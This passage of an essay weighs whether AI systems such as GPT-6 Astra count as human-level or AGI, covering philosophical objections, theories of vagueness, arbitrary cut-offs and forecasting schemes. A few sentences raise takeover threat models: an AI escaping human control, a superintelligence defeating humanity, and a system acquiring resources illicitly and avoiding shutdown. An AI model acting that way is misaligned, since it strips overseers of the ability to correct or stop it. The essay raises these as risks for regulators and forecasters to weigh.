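Brian Leiter, who runs Leiter Reports, gives a more specific example of an expert task where good test results could mislead. Law professors have found that language models decide cases more like law students than like judges. Leiter thinks this is because judges sometimes base decisions partly on policy or politics and leave those reasons out of their written opinions, so a model trained on the opinions never learns them. One commenter called that ignorance rather than a lack of intelligence, but it is still a gap for someone who needs the model to do a judge's work.

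### Behaviour and what lies behind it

Chen and colleagues argue that we infer other people's understanding from what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and that we should judge machines the same way.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin replied on Daily Nous that behaviour alone can't be enough to show intelligence. An enormous look-up table that listed a sensible response to every possible typed message would pass any test by keyboard, he argued, yet have no intelligence at all. When we judge a person, we also know that a human brain produced the answers, and he counts that knowledge as legitimate evidence.

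No one could build the table, because 26 letters and a space allow about 10^86 possible messages of 60 characters, and the observable universe contains only around 10^80 atoms. Maudlin says the size doesn't matter, because language models show that an unintelligent system can produce mostly good answers without being so big. But this assumes that language models are unintelligent, which Chen disputes.

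The table does show that it matters how a system produces its answers. Some of the evidence about this favours the models. A commenter on Leiter Reports cites studies of the models' internal workings, including how they pick up new patterns from a prompt, and thinks the results are hard to explain as mere interpolation between training examples. The commenter is still less confident than Chen and colleagues that AI has reached human level.

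Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, objects to the definition itself. He thinks it is circular, since a "cognitive" task is usually one that requires intelligence. He also thinks it is too broad, because something that only imitates intelligence could satisfy it, as pyrite satisfies the definition of gold as a yellowish metal. Finally, he objects that it lists things intelligence makes possible, such as mathematics and language, instead of defining intelligence itself. In his view, intelligence consists of forming abstract concepts, combining them into propositions and reasoning from one proposition to another. He argues that computers respond only to the physical form of symbols and never grasp their meaning, so improving an AI does not make it intelligent, just as improving a conjuring trick does not make it magic.

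Chen and colleagues hold that intelligence is a functional property that different materials can realise. If they are right, being intelligent consists only in being able to do the right things, and a perfect imitation of intelligence would be intelligent. They could also argue that people can recognise intelligence from clear cases without a definition, just as they recognised gold from samples long before anyone knew about atomic numbers. But people also mistook pyrite for gold, and Feser thinks no amount of behaviour could reveal the difference between real intelligence and an imitation.

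Feser's dispute with them has little to do with uneven abilities. He argues that even a computer with no gaps would lack intelligence, and that the forgetful system lacks it for a reason unrelated to its forgetting. A reader of his blog pointed out that computers able to do every human job would have massive consequences whether or not they were "really" intelligent.

### From general intelligence to AGI

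AGI is short for artificial general intelligence, but the blog post *Turing cycles* argues that having general intelligence and being an AGI are different ideas, and that the article by Chen and colleagues slips from one to the other. Even if current models have general intelligence, calling them AGIs suggests something like Commander Data from *Star Trek*, because people often use the term to mean superintelligence. Chen and colleagues say that they don't mean superintelligence. The post adds that human-level intelligence is a "grab bag" of abilities, so the answer to the question in the article's title is yes in one sense and no in another.

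The post's history of the term is doubtful. It says people adopted "AGI" recently because companies had begun to call all machine learning AI, but Gubrud and Legg had each come up with the term by 2001. The complaint is still fair. As Molaison's case showed, general intelligence isn't enough to meet a definition of AGI based on work.

Chen and colleagues could answer that they began with "almost all cognitive tasks", which is close to how many people define AGI. Geoffrey Hinton, for instance, requires AI to be at least as good as humans at nearly all cognitive things. This answer would remove the slip, but Chen and colleagues would then have to show that current systems can do almost all of those tasks, and a few tiers of impressive examples aren't enough.

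Benjamin Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, checked the models of early 2026 against four prominent definitions and concluded that they failed every one:

| Definition | What it requires | Todd's reason for saying no |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, "Competent AGI" | The median of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks | Models had reached only the "Emerging" level |
| *A Definition of AGI* | Full marks in ten domains | GPT-5 scored 57 per cent, and he doubted that later models would reach 100 |
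| Hinton | At least human level at nearly all cognitive tasks | Models were worse than almost everyone at several of them |
| OpenAI's charter | Better than people at most economically valuable work | For most jobs, employers would still prefer a person |

He thought models were worse than almost all humans at organising a contractor to decorate a bathroom, steering a drone, running a vending machine while someone tries to scam them, and learning from more than about a week's experience. He also thought they often failed at simple web navigation, but that weakness has probably shrunk. GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*.

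Todd and Chen's group agree that current models are impressively general and that the exact line for AGI is arbitrary. They differ mainly over whom to compare the models with and what the term "AGI" is for. Chen's group asks whether a model deserves the credit we give any ordinary person. Todd wants a comparison with skilled people, because employers don't hire at random. He also wants to reserve "AGI" for systems that could work as independent agents and transform the economy, and worries that using the term now makes AGI seem unimportant. Those concerns about the term are a reason to choose a demanding definition, but they aren't evidence that today's models lack general intelligence.

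### Is GPT-6 Astra an AGI?

People had claimed that AGI had arrived before Astra. *AGI is Here*, a forum post from February 2026, applied the label to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 because they met the standard its author would have set in 2018, which included novel reasoning, planning and achieving goals. After Astra's release on 3 September, the heads of large companies made the claim too.

At the launch briefing, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). The term had once been a trigger in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, but no longer was. Siegler concludes that AGI has become a marketing term. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, recently said the same and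 called the term irrelevant.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote more bluntly that "AGI has arrived". He is hardly a neutral judge, since OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's processors (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). Huang had also said earlier in the year that AGI already existed. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* (2026) notes that he was then thinking of an AI agent that makes a billion-dollar app whose popularity fades after a while. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

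Marcus replied that Huang had given neither evidence nor a definition. Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026) quotes Marcus as saying that this "simply muddies the waters". Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had drawn up ten criteria for AGI, and Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* (2026) reports Marcus's estimate that Astra might meet one or two. ARC Prize had also declined to call Astra an AGI.

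Two Australian researchers gave different reasons for doubting that Astra is AGI in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). Toby Walsh said he was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation, said that no definition of AGI was stable enough to judge Astra against.

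With the standard stated, it is easier to see which questions are about Astra and which are about the word:

| Standard | Verdict on Astra | Evidence | Open question of fact | Open question about the standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most tasks | Unknown | 72.6% on computer use, 59.3% on office tasks and 41.4% on automating workflows, which Business Standard reports without human scores | How would people do on the same tasks? | Which tasks count, and which people? |
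| Every domain | Probably not | No published scores by domain. Language models in general still had weak long-term memory in late 2026 | How much does Astra retain after a month's work? | Do notes count as memory? |
| No gap found by adversarial testers | Unknown | No published search of the kind Legg proposes. Walsh's remark is a prediction | What would testers find in two months? | Does one trivial failure matter? |
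| An average of 100% on the ten domains | Score unknown, probably below 100% | GPT-5 scored 57 or 58. Nobody seems to have published a score for Astra | What is Astra's score? | Should every domain have to be perfect? |

Two of the four verdicts are unknown, and the other two rest on what we know about language models in general. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on many tests, but Live Science reports that Artificial Analysis found it worse at customer service, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents. After the launch, OpenAI changed Astra's published hallucination rate from 4.2 to 2.0 per cent, then changed it back. Two Stanford researchers blamed such shifts on rerunning tests with slightly different settings to find the best score.

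Better testing could answer the factual questions, but it wouldn't make everyone agree. Brockman said earlier in 2026 that AGI would "still be jagged", and that what mattered was a high minimum level of performance on almost any intellectual task people do on a computer. Walsh took the claim about Astra to mean that it had matched all human cognitive abilities. If Astra failed a puzzle that an eight-year-old could solve, that would disprove the claim as Walsh understood it, but Brockman could say he expected something like it.

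## Whether every cut-off is arbitrary

If one trivial failure doesn't stop a system from being human-level, a second presumably doesn't either. But anyone who keeps reasoning this way will end up overlooking a thousand failures, and by then the system may have no human-level abilities left.

### One more gap

To make the problem exact, suppose a test covers a thousand small abilities, and a gap is an ability in which the system falls short of people. The argument then has two premises and a conclusion:

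- A system with no gaps is human-level.
- If a system with n gaps is human-level, so is a system with n + 1 gaps.
- Therefore, a system with a thousand gaps is human-level.

The same argument also works in reverse. If a system with a thousand gaps isn't human-level, and closing one small gap never makes a system human-level, then a system with no gaps isn't human-level either.

Philosophers call this a sorites argument, from the Greek word for a heap, because the original version was about how many grains of wheat make a heap. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), such an argument needs a series of cases ordered along a dimension that decides whether the word applies. Neighbouring cases must differ only slightly, and the word must be true of the first case and false of the last.

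"Human-level" meets these conditions only if the gaps are all minor and much alike. Losing the ability to tell two similar tunes apart is a small step, but losing all memory overnight is a large one because it damages so many other abilities. The sorites argument therefore gives a reason to doubt a line between, say, 62 and 63 minor gaps, but not a line between a system that confuses similar tunes and one that forgets everything overnight.

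The second premise can't be right, since it implies that if a system with no gaps is human-level, so is a system with nothing but gaps. In standard logic, however, denying the premise means accepting that for some number n, a system with n gaps is human-level and a system with n + 1 isn't. That is hard to believe if the extra gap is minor. Mahtani's *Vagueness* (2018) names three of the most popular theories that try to solve this problem: the epistemic theory, supervaluationism and the degree theory of truth.

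According to the epistemic theory, the sharp boundary exists. Timothy Williamson, the theory's best-known defender, argues that when someone takes sand away from a heap, removing one particular grain turns it into something that isn't a heap, although nobody can ever find out which grain. On this view, the second premise fails at exactly one step, perhaps from 62 gaps to 63. Williamson thinks that the way people use a word fixes its boundary, but in a way that is as hard to predict as the weather months ahead. He also thinks that knowledge requires a margin for error. If the limit is 62, someone who calls a 62-gap system human-level is right only by luck, because they would almost certainly have said the same of a system with 63.

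Wright (1995), in *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness*, argues that anyone who thinks vague words have hidden exact boundaries must make it credible that these boundaries exist and explain why we don't know where they are. Showing that a boundary exists looks even harder for "human-level" than for "heap". People have talked about heaps for centuries, but "human-level AI" is a few decades old, and the people who use it most can't agree on which humans they mean. It is hard to see how their usage could set the cut-off at 62 rather than 63.

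If Williamson is right, a borderline system either is or isn't human-level, but no test could reveal which. He thinks that when usage is evenly balanced between applying a word and withholding it, the word doesn't apply, because a statement is false unless something makes it true. If usage of "human-level" were evenly balanced for some system, that system would not be human-level. But someone who started with the word "subhuman" could use the same reasoning to conclude that the system isn't subhuman.

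Supervaluationism doesn't posit a hidden boundary. In *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, Fine (1975) treats a vague word's meaning as incomplete, and proposes that a vague sentence is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making it completely precise. If the acceptable limits for "human-level" range from 20 gaps to 200, a system with 5 gaps is human-level because it is within all of them, and a system with 600 isn't because it exceeds them all. The statement that a system with 90 gaps is human-level is neither true nor false, because 90 is within some of the limits and exceeds others.

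Each of these limits makes one extra gap decisive, so it is true that some extra gap makes the difference. But each limit puts the change in a different place, so this isn't true of any particular gap. The second premise is therefore false, even though no single step is false. Many philosophers find this hard to accept, because it means that "there is a number such that..." can be true without being true of any number.

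Supervaluationism handles comparisons well. Suppose system A has 90 gaps, system B has the same 90 plus ten more, and both are borderline cases. It is still true that if B is human-level, then A is too, because any acceptable limit high enough to include B also includes A.

Fine also distinguishes vagueness from ambiguity, in which a word has more than one meaning. "Human-level" is ambiguous because it may refer to typical adults or to experts, but a speaker can clear that up by saying which. It is also vague about how many gaps it allows, and a speaker can't settle that by reporting what the word means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* gives the example of someone who uses "child" for anyone under eighteen, taking a liberty with the word for a special purpose. A definition of AGI that allows exactly one gap takes a similar liberty, so it is fair to ask what its purpose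 is.

Degree theories let a statement be partly true, on a scale from 0 to 1. If each of the thousand gaps takes away a thousandth, "this system is human-level" is 0.95 true of a system with 50 gaps and 0.5 true of one with 500. On a common version of the theory, an if-then statement falls short of 1 only by the amount that its second half is less true than its first. Every step in the sorites argument is then 0.999 true, which explains why each one seems reasonable, but the losses over a thousand steps add up to a completely false conclusion.

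The scores that evaluators give AI systems aren't degrees of truth, though they make this theory seem to suit AI systems best. A man who is 1.2 metres tall is two-thirds as tall as a man of 1.8 metres, but that doesn't make it two-thirds true that he is tall. Likewise, GPT-5's score of 58 per cent doesn't make it 58 per cent true that GPT-5 is an AGI.

Degrees of truth also need a single scale, and some cases don't fit on one. If two reddish patches differ in both hue and brightness, there may be no answer to which is redder. The same could be true of two AI systems if one has a better memory and the other sees better. Fine also objects that, under the usual rules for degrees of truth, if it is half true that a system is human-level, it is also half true that the system both is and isn't human-level. He thinks a contradiction like that is completely false.

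None of these theories specifies how many gaps a human-level system can have, but a system with a thousand gaps isn't human-level under any of them. On these theories, "human-level" is vague, like "tall" and "old", with clear cases on both sides. The philosopher Peter Unger once concluded that vague words such as "heap" apply to nothing. If he was right, no AI is human-level, but the same reasoning also implies that no one is bald.

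### Three complaints about arbitrary lines

Calling a cut-off arbitrary can mean that the exact number could have been different, that the list of domains has no principled basis, or that the cut-off doesn't correspond to any real difference between systems. People often treat these as the same objection, but the first is much weaker than the other two.

The age of majority is a useful cut-off, even though the exact age is partly arbitrary. England and Wales lowered it from 21 to 18 in 1970, and 19 would probably have worked too. People mature a great deal between 10 and 25, though nobody's judgment improves overnight on an eighteenth birthday. Anyone can check a date of birth in seconds, whereas a test of maturity would be slow, expensive and easy to abuse.

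Doctors use a similar cut-off for obesity. They divide a person's weight in kilograms by the square of their height in metres, and a result above 30 counts as obese. For someone 1.8 metres tall, the cut-off is 97.2 kilograms, so drinking a large glass of water could put them over it without affecting their health. But the risk of diabetes and several other diseases rises with weight, and a clinic needs some rule for deciding whom to treat.

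The philosopher Diana Raffman's theory of vagueness helps explain why such lines can be harmless. On her theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, there are several places where a speaker may stop applying a vague word. If two competent speakers go down through the ages of ballerinas, one might stop saying "old" at 33 and the other at 32, and neither makes a mistake. Each stopping place is arbitrary, so it doesn't bind people who stop elsewhere. A parliament can make one of them binding, but someone who writes a definition of AGI usually can't.

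A choice can be arbitrary in this sense and still be better than another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests judging a precise version of a vague word by its simplicity, its fruitfulness and how much established usage it preserves. Requiring nine domains out of ten is as simple as requiring three, but it draws the line among cases people were already unsure about, while requiring three would admit systems that hardly anyone would call human-level.

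The complaint about the list of domains is more serious when another reasonable list would reverse the verdict. The obesity formula has a similar problem because it doesn't distinguish fat from muscle. It can classify a fit rugby player as obese, and raising the limit from 30 to 31 won't fix that. For AGI, one gap became twelve on the memory specialist's list, and even a list made in good faith can leave out something important.

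Trying several lists can show how much the choice of list matters. The forgetful system falls short on any list that includes remembering the day before, so that finding is secure, but the number of gaps it has depends on the list.

A cut-off that matches no real difference between systems is a problem when people use it to make predictions. Meeting the threshold in a ninth domain would change far more if that domain were memory than if it were music, so the number of domains where a system meets the threshold is a poor guide to what it will be able to do next.

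People can also create a difference by attaching consequences to a line. An eighteen-year-old can sign a binding contract because the law sets the line at eighteen. OpenAI and Microsoft attached contractual consequences to reaching AGI, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* traces how the arrangement changed. Under the terms in force from 2019, OpenAI reportedly made the initial decision about whether it had reached AGI. In October 2025 the companies announced that an independent panel would verify any such declaration, and that Microsoft's exclusive rights would last until the panel had done so. In April 2026 they made Microsoft's licence non-exclusive, and payments no longer depended on technological milestones.

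The companies' public statements don't explain the last change. Whatever the reason, a contract with that much money at stake needs a precise line and a judge whom both sides trust. OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI in terms of "most economically valuable work", provides neither.

### Human-level from far away and close up

Even if everyone agreed on a list of abilities and a cut-off score, "human-level" might still be the wrong thing to look for. In an online discussion of a scheme that divides AGI into four phases, one commenter compared the term to the direction "towards my house", which is clear from two miles away but meaningless inside the house. The commenter thought that "human-level" was useful while AI was far below people, but that we now need a more detailed map, with separate places for working memory, knowledge, planning, creativity and learning.

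Suppose a system is scored in ten domains, where 100 is human level. Its scores are 50, 60, 70 and so on up to 140, and each rises by 10 points a year.

| Meaning of "human-level" | Years until the system qualifies | Average score by then | Highest score by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average reaches 100 | 0.5 | 100 | 145 |
| Nine domains reach 100 | 4 | 135 | 180 |
| All ten domains reach 100 | 5 | 145 | 190 |

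These three dates would have been practically the same to a forecaster in 1970, but they are up to four and a half years apart, and people living through that period would see the system change enormously.

By the time a system reaches human level in its weakest domain, it is far above human level in most of the others. AI Impacts (2014), a research project on the future of AI, warned that the first machine to match people at every skill might therefore seem "very super-human" rather than human-level. It also considered a looser definition, under which a machine is human-level if its strengths make up for its weaknesses enough to make it competitive with a person, but found this hard to define usefully. Companies will pay more for some machines than for a person, and in that sense even a microscope might be superhuman.

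In a short forum post, Simon Möller concludes that people should say "AGI" instead of "human-level AGI", because "human-level" makes them expect something rather like a human. He is probably right that it does. But he also accepts a definition of AGI as a system that does any cognitive task at least as well as a human, so the term would still depend on a comparison with humans.

In *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, from Keep the Future Human, the physicist Anthony Aguirre agrees with much of this. He argues that people differ too much for there to be one human level, and that AI will be far above people in some abilities while still below them in others. He still uses the labels because he thinks they correspond to important thresholds in AI's effects on society. In his scheme, a "human-competitive" system is like a smart temp who needs supervision, and an "expert-competitive" one does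 technical work that people can rely on. His "full" AGI matches top experts at essentially all cognitive tasks, which no human does.

Choosing cut-offs for their effects is a good answer to the complaint that they mark no difference. The answer would be stronger with evidence that the effects change at those points rather than grow steadily as the systems improve.

In another reply to the comment about the house, someone suggested measuring only a system's power to change the world. A weakness in working memory would then matter only if it reduced what the system could achieve. They admitted that nobody has a good way to measure this power, but thought the approach would preserve most of the term's value for safety planning.

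This restores a single direction but changes the subject. A thousand copies of the forgetful system with a large budget could have more power than any individual person and still not remember yesterday. Power has several dimensions too, since winning an election and designing a virus take different abilities.

The comparison with a house also supports a less drastic conclusion. Someone indoors can still walk towards the kitchen, and in the same way "human-level at remembering last week's work" has a fairly definite meaning even if "human-level" on its own no longer does.

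### Scoring the definitions

If several lines are permissible, people need some way to choose between them. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, a 2026 preprint by J. E. Aguilera Briones, rates definitions of AGI as high, partial or low on five criteria. The aim is to find out whether a definition could settle public disputes about whether a system is AGI. Its ratings for *A Definition of AGI* are as follows:

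| Criterion | What it asks | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operationalizability | Is there a test whose result competent judges would agree on? | High | It adapts standard psychological tests that other people can repeat |
| Generality | Does it require breadth across different domains, or success on unfamiliar tasks? | High | An earlier theory fixed the ten domains, so nobody can quietly drop one after seeing the results |
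| Explicitness on autonomy | Does it state whether the system must set its own goals? | Partial | It seems not to require this, but doesn't state whether answering prompts is enough |
| Reference standard | Is it clear whom or what the system must match? | High | It names the well-educated adult |
| Procedural stability | Will the same rule give comparable results over time? | Partial | Its authors could still change the tests, the weights or the treatment of memory |

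The ratings for operationalizability and the reference standard seem too high, since *A Definition of AGI* has no official data set for machines and reports no results from a sample of educated adults.

No definition rates high on everything. François Chollet's definition of intelligence, based on how efficiently a system learns unfamiliar tasks, gets the same five ratings as *A Definition of AGI*. The definition in OpenAI's charter rates partial on all five. The loose claim that AGI is whatever beats people at most cognitive tasks rates lowest, with one partial and four lows. This is mainly because whoever makes the claim can choose the tasks, and the people the system is compared with, after seeing the results.

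Aguilera Briones adds an audit of who wrote each definition, who gains from the verdict, who certifies it, who can check it and who can revise it. The audit has no score, because someone with an interest in a definition can still be right. The audit of *A Definition of AGI* found no documented financial stake in any verdict, but also no outside check on the results.

The preprint acknowledges that one person chose the criteria, picked the definitions and assigned all the ratings. Nobody has yet tested whether other raters would agree. The criteria also don't cover whether the cut-off marks any difference in the world, so a definition that required a system to beat the median adult at ten very different parlour games, under fixed rules, could do well on all five criteria. The omission makes some sense if the goal is to settle disputes, and the preprint accepts that someone who wanted to forecast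 AI or manage its risks would weigh the criteria differently.

### Giving up the term

Some researchers would rather not choose a definition of AGI. According to the preprint, they think people disagree about AGI because they disagree about which abilities matter and which futures are worth building, so more evidence about AI systems won't produce a shared definition. In 2025 Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argued that AI researchers should stop treating AGI as their guiding goal, partly because it creates an illusion that they all want the same thing, and recommended more specific goals instead.

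Setting specific goals is good advice for much of AI research. A team that wants a system to remember a month's work can make that its goal and know when it has succeeded. The best reply is that a collection of specific goals leaves out the ability to deal with problems nobody thought to list. Goertzel included that ability in his 2007 definition, and Chollet tries to measure it. Researchers can pursue it without agreeing on a cut-off, just as a school can try to educate its pupils without deciding how much knowledge makes a person educated.

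Also in 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AGI isn't a milestone, because no level of ability will suddenly transform the economy. Businesses take years to adopt a new technology, whatever it can do in a laboratory. Cost also matters, and AI Impacts describes an AI that can do everything a person does but costs ten billion dollars a year to run. It would be human-level in one sense, but hardly any employer would replace a worker with it. AI Impacts also cautions that predictions about human-level AI may come true before any system technically qualifies.

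These are strong reasons not to expect the economy to change on the day a system passes its last test. They apply less to what a system might do without anyone's permission, because that doesn't depend on thousands of firms deciding to buy it. AI Impacts accordingly treats cost as crucial for questions about jobs, but not for whether an AI would acquire resources illicitly. A regulator concerned about that danger would want to know whether a system can break into computers, raise money and avoid being shut down, and could ignore unrelated weaknesses such as tone-deafness.

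## Using classification schemes to calibrate discussion and forecasts

A regulator who worries about a few dangerous abilities doesn't need the term AGI, but most arguments about the future of AI still use it. If one person expects AGI by 2030 and another doesn't expect it before 2050, they may disagree about how fast AI is improving, or they may agree about that but have different systems in mind. A set of named definitions can help them find out which.

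A discussion is calibrated when people mean the same thing by "AGI", whereas a forecaster is calibrated when events happen about as often as her stated probabilities imply. If she gives 70 per cent to each of a hundred events, about 70 of them should happen. A rough shared description is enough for comparing opinions, but a forecaster needs a rule that will settle, years later, whether the event happened.

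### Eighteen names for AGI

*The problem with the current state of AGI definitions* (Yitz, 2022) warns that without agreed definitions, debates about when AGI will arrive become "meaningless exchanges of words". It offers 18 named definitions, most of them testable. The easiest to meet is Nano AGI, which only has to beat random guessing on a multiple-choice test that its developers didn't train it on. Harder ones include Truck AGI, which can drive a truck from the US East Coast to the West Coast, and Lawyer AGI, which can win a court case against a human lawyer when the outcome isn't obvious beforehand. At the other extreme, Impossible AGI is for people who think no silicon-based system could ever qualify.

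Most of these labels allow any weakness outside the task they name. Lawyer AGI, for example, may be unable to drive. Hyperhuman AGI allows no gaps, since it must be able to do everything that any human can do with a computer. Another entry requires a system to replace more than half of all human jobs. But no entry specifically describes a virtually human-level system, which can do nearly everything. Such a system would qualify for several of the easier labels but not for Hyperhuman AGI.

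Two systems with the same label can also have different abilities. If each can replace 51 per cent of jobs, both qualify under the jobs definition, but as few as 2 per cent of all jobs could be ones that both systems can do. Someone who knew only the label couldn't tell whether a system could do accounts or lay bricks.

Some of the definitions combine several tests, and one commenter objected that this gives developers another target to game. Developers who know which four tests count can train for those and neglect the abilities the tests were supposed to represent. Another commenter pointed out that new definitions usually add to the old ones instead of replacing them. A third noticed a flaw in Nano AGI, which has to beat chance by a statistically significant margin. On a test of 10,000 questions with four options each, a score of 26 per cent would be enough, because even a tiny advantage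 over chance is statistically significant on a test that long.

The most useful suggestion in the comments was to attach predictions and worries to the labels. For example, someone could write that a system meeting one definition wouldn't alarm them but a system meeting another would. Readers who dislike both definitions could still see what the writer believes.

### Phases and levels

Another forum writer divides AGI into four phases. A below-human AGI is capable across many tasks but worse than people on average, and the writer puts the chatbots of the time in this phase. A human-level AGI can do a wide range of the valuable tasks that people normally do, though not necessarily all of them. A moderately superhuman AGI regularly does things that no human could have done. A superintelligent AGI would defeat all of humanity in a struggle for power.

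The phases in this scheme are blurry bands, and a system in one band may have some abilities that are much better or worse than the band suggests. A virtually human-level system therefore belongs in the human-level phase despite its gaps. A solidly human-level system would belong there too, unless it was good enough for a higher phase, so the scheme doesn't separate the two.

The phases also have different criteria: average ability for the lowest, the range of tasks for the next, feats beyond any human for the third, and power for the last. Suppose a system forgets everything overnight but can prove theorems that no mathematician has been able to prove. Its proofs would put it in the moderately superhuman phase, but it might not be able to do enough ordinary work to count as human-level.

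The phases still helped two people locate a disagreement. The scheme's author thought human-level AGI might begin in 2025, moderately superhuman AGI in 2028 and superintelligent AGI in 2035. A commenter expected human-level AGI between 2025 and 2027, moderately superhuman AGI 4 to 12 months later, and superintelligent AGI 1 to 8 months after that. They nearly agreed about when human-level AGI would begin, but they disagreed about the length of the moderately superhuman phase, during which the author thought people would still have a fighting chance against an AI that had escaped their control. The author allowed seven years for that phase, and the commenter allowed eight months at most.

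Either forecast would be hard to score, though, because two people could read the definition correctly and still disagree about whether the best systems of 2025 could do a wide range of valuable tasks.

OpenAI's own scale, as reported by Bloomberg, has five levels: conversation, reasoning at the standard of someone with a doctorate, acting as an agent, coming up with innovations, and doing the work of a whole organisation. A forum critic objected that the higher levels seem to describe superintelligence, although OpenAI was supposed to be measuring progress towards human-level AI. The critic also argued that the five may not be levels, because a system could reach a higher one without the ones below it. For example, many people act independently without being able to reason like someone with a doctorate, and some organisations run grocery stores or taxi companies without employing anyone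 who has one.

Uneven systems don't fit on a ladder, where each level includes all the levels below it. If a system can have or lack each of the five abilities, there are 32 possible combinations, and a ladder describes only six of them, counting the system that has none. The critic thought OpenAI's next model might be an agent that couldn't reason at doctoral level, or an innovator that couldn't work alone for several days. OpenAI could give each system the highest level it reaches without missing an ability, but then an excellent agent that reasons poorly would stay at level one.

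However, the critic's examples show only that people don't acquire these abilities in a fixed order. A company might still develop them in roughly the order it planned. The ladder would then describe that company's progress well enough, but it would be a poor guide to another company's models.

### How the definition moves the date

Shane Legg expects full AGI, which covers even exceptional human achievements, three to six years after minimal AGI, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. If minimal AGI arrived in 2028, full AGI would follow between 2031 and 2034. Both forecasts reflect the same person's view of AI progress, so the difference between them is due to the definitions.

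The forecasting site Metaculus has two well-known questions, one about when the first "weakly general" AI system will arrive and one about when the first "general" system will. On 26 October 2026 the median forecasts were 3 September 2027 and 8 November 2030, more than three years apart. In late July they had been August 2028 and October 2032. The release of GPT-6 Astra between the two sets of forecasts probably explains part of the change.

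An older version of the easier question, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, sets four tests that a typical college-educated person could easily complete:

- Reliably pass a Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Silver Prize, a contest for chatbots.
- Score at least 90 per cent on a set of Winograd schemas, which are short sentences that take common sense to interpret.
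- Reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, using only images of the pages. The system's training data must include fewer than ten SAT exams.
- Learn the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play.

A single system has to pass all four tests. It must also be integrated enough to explain its reasoning on an exam question, for instance, so a developer can't bundle four specialised programs together. A system that fails even one test does not resolve the question.

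But a weakness doesn't matter if none of the tests measures it. The forgetful system could qualify if it learned the game in one day. A much more capable system could fail because its developers had trained it on eleven SAT exams, which isn't a weakness in any ordinary sense.

For the easier Metaculus question, forecasters put a quarter of the probability on dates before 23 September 2026, which had already passed. Some of those forecasts may be out of date, but forecasters may also suspect that an existing system would qualify. The older rules allow for this because they count from the day someone publicly describes the system, even if judges only decide later that it qualifies. In a disputed case, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority vote.

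The harder question has a different set of four tests. The version copied in March 2026 on Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* requires the system to pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try hard to expose the machine. The system must also control a robot well enough to assemble a detailed model of a 1979 Ferrari racing car, or something equivalent, and average at least 90 per cent on a large multiple-choice exam. For the fourth test, in programming, the version that Yitz copied for the 2022 list required the system to solve at least 90 per cent of a set of interview-level problems on its first try.

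The question can't resolve if the robot fails to build the car, however well the system does on everything else, but it can now resolve despite a weakness in one exam subject. An earlier version, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised*, required at least 75 per cent in every subject as well as the 90 per cent average. The exam has 57 subjects, and each question has four possible answers. Under the newer rule, which requires only the average, a system with full marks in 50 subjects could guess at random in the other seven and still average about 91 per cent. Because strong subjects can now compensate for weak ones, someone who forecast a date in 2022 was answering a slightly different question from someone forecasting now.

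Matthew Barnett, who wrote the version in Yitz's list, came to think it was out of date and proposed a single, tougher test. Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) describes a conversation of at least two hours with judges who are experts on how AI systems fail. The AI passes if at least half of the judges rate it as more human than at least a fifth of the human participants. In October 2025 the median forecast was 10 May 2029. A weakness counts only if the judges can find it during the conversation, so the test could miss the forgetful system's weakness if they don't come back the next day.

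The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of AI experts called LEAP. The institute's definition in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* requires a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do this on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, at no more than five times the cost of a person. It can therefore have gaps in every occupation, as long as they cover no more than 10 per cent of those tasks in any one. A system that can't remember last week could still qualify as an accountant if only 5 per cent of an accountant's tasks require that memory. If 30 per cent of a marriage counselor's tasks require it, the system fails the whole definition.

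The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists under this definition. The widely quoted date of 2050 is the median if that happens. The corresponding quartiles are 2039 and 2065. Overall, then, these figures imply a chance of only about 40 per cent by 2050, which is half of 80 per cent. The chance reaches 50 per cent in about 2057, if it rises steadily between the published dates. (This is approximate, since the published medians needn't all come from the same expert.)

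| Forecast | What would count | Does one failure block it? | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general" | Four tests of conversation, common sense, mathematics and game playing | Yes, if it's one of the four tests | Median September 2027 |
| Metaculus, long Turing test | Two hours with expert judges | Only if it gives the machine away | Median May 2029, as of October 2025 |
| Metaculus, "general" | Four tests, including building a model car | Yes, but a weak exam subject doesn't | Median November 2030 |
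| Legg, minimal AGI | Cognitive tasks that people typically do | Yes | 50% by 2028 |
| Legg, full AGI | The whole range of human cognition | Yes | Three to six years after minimal AGI |
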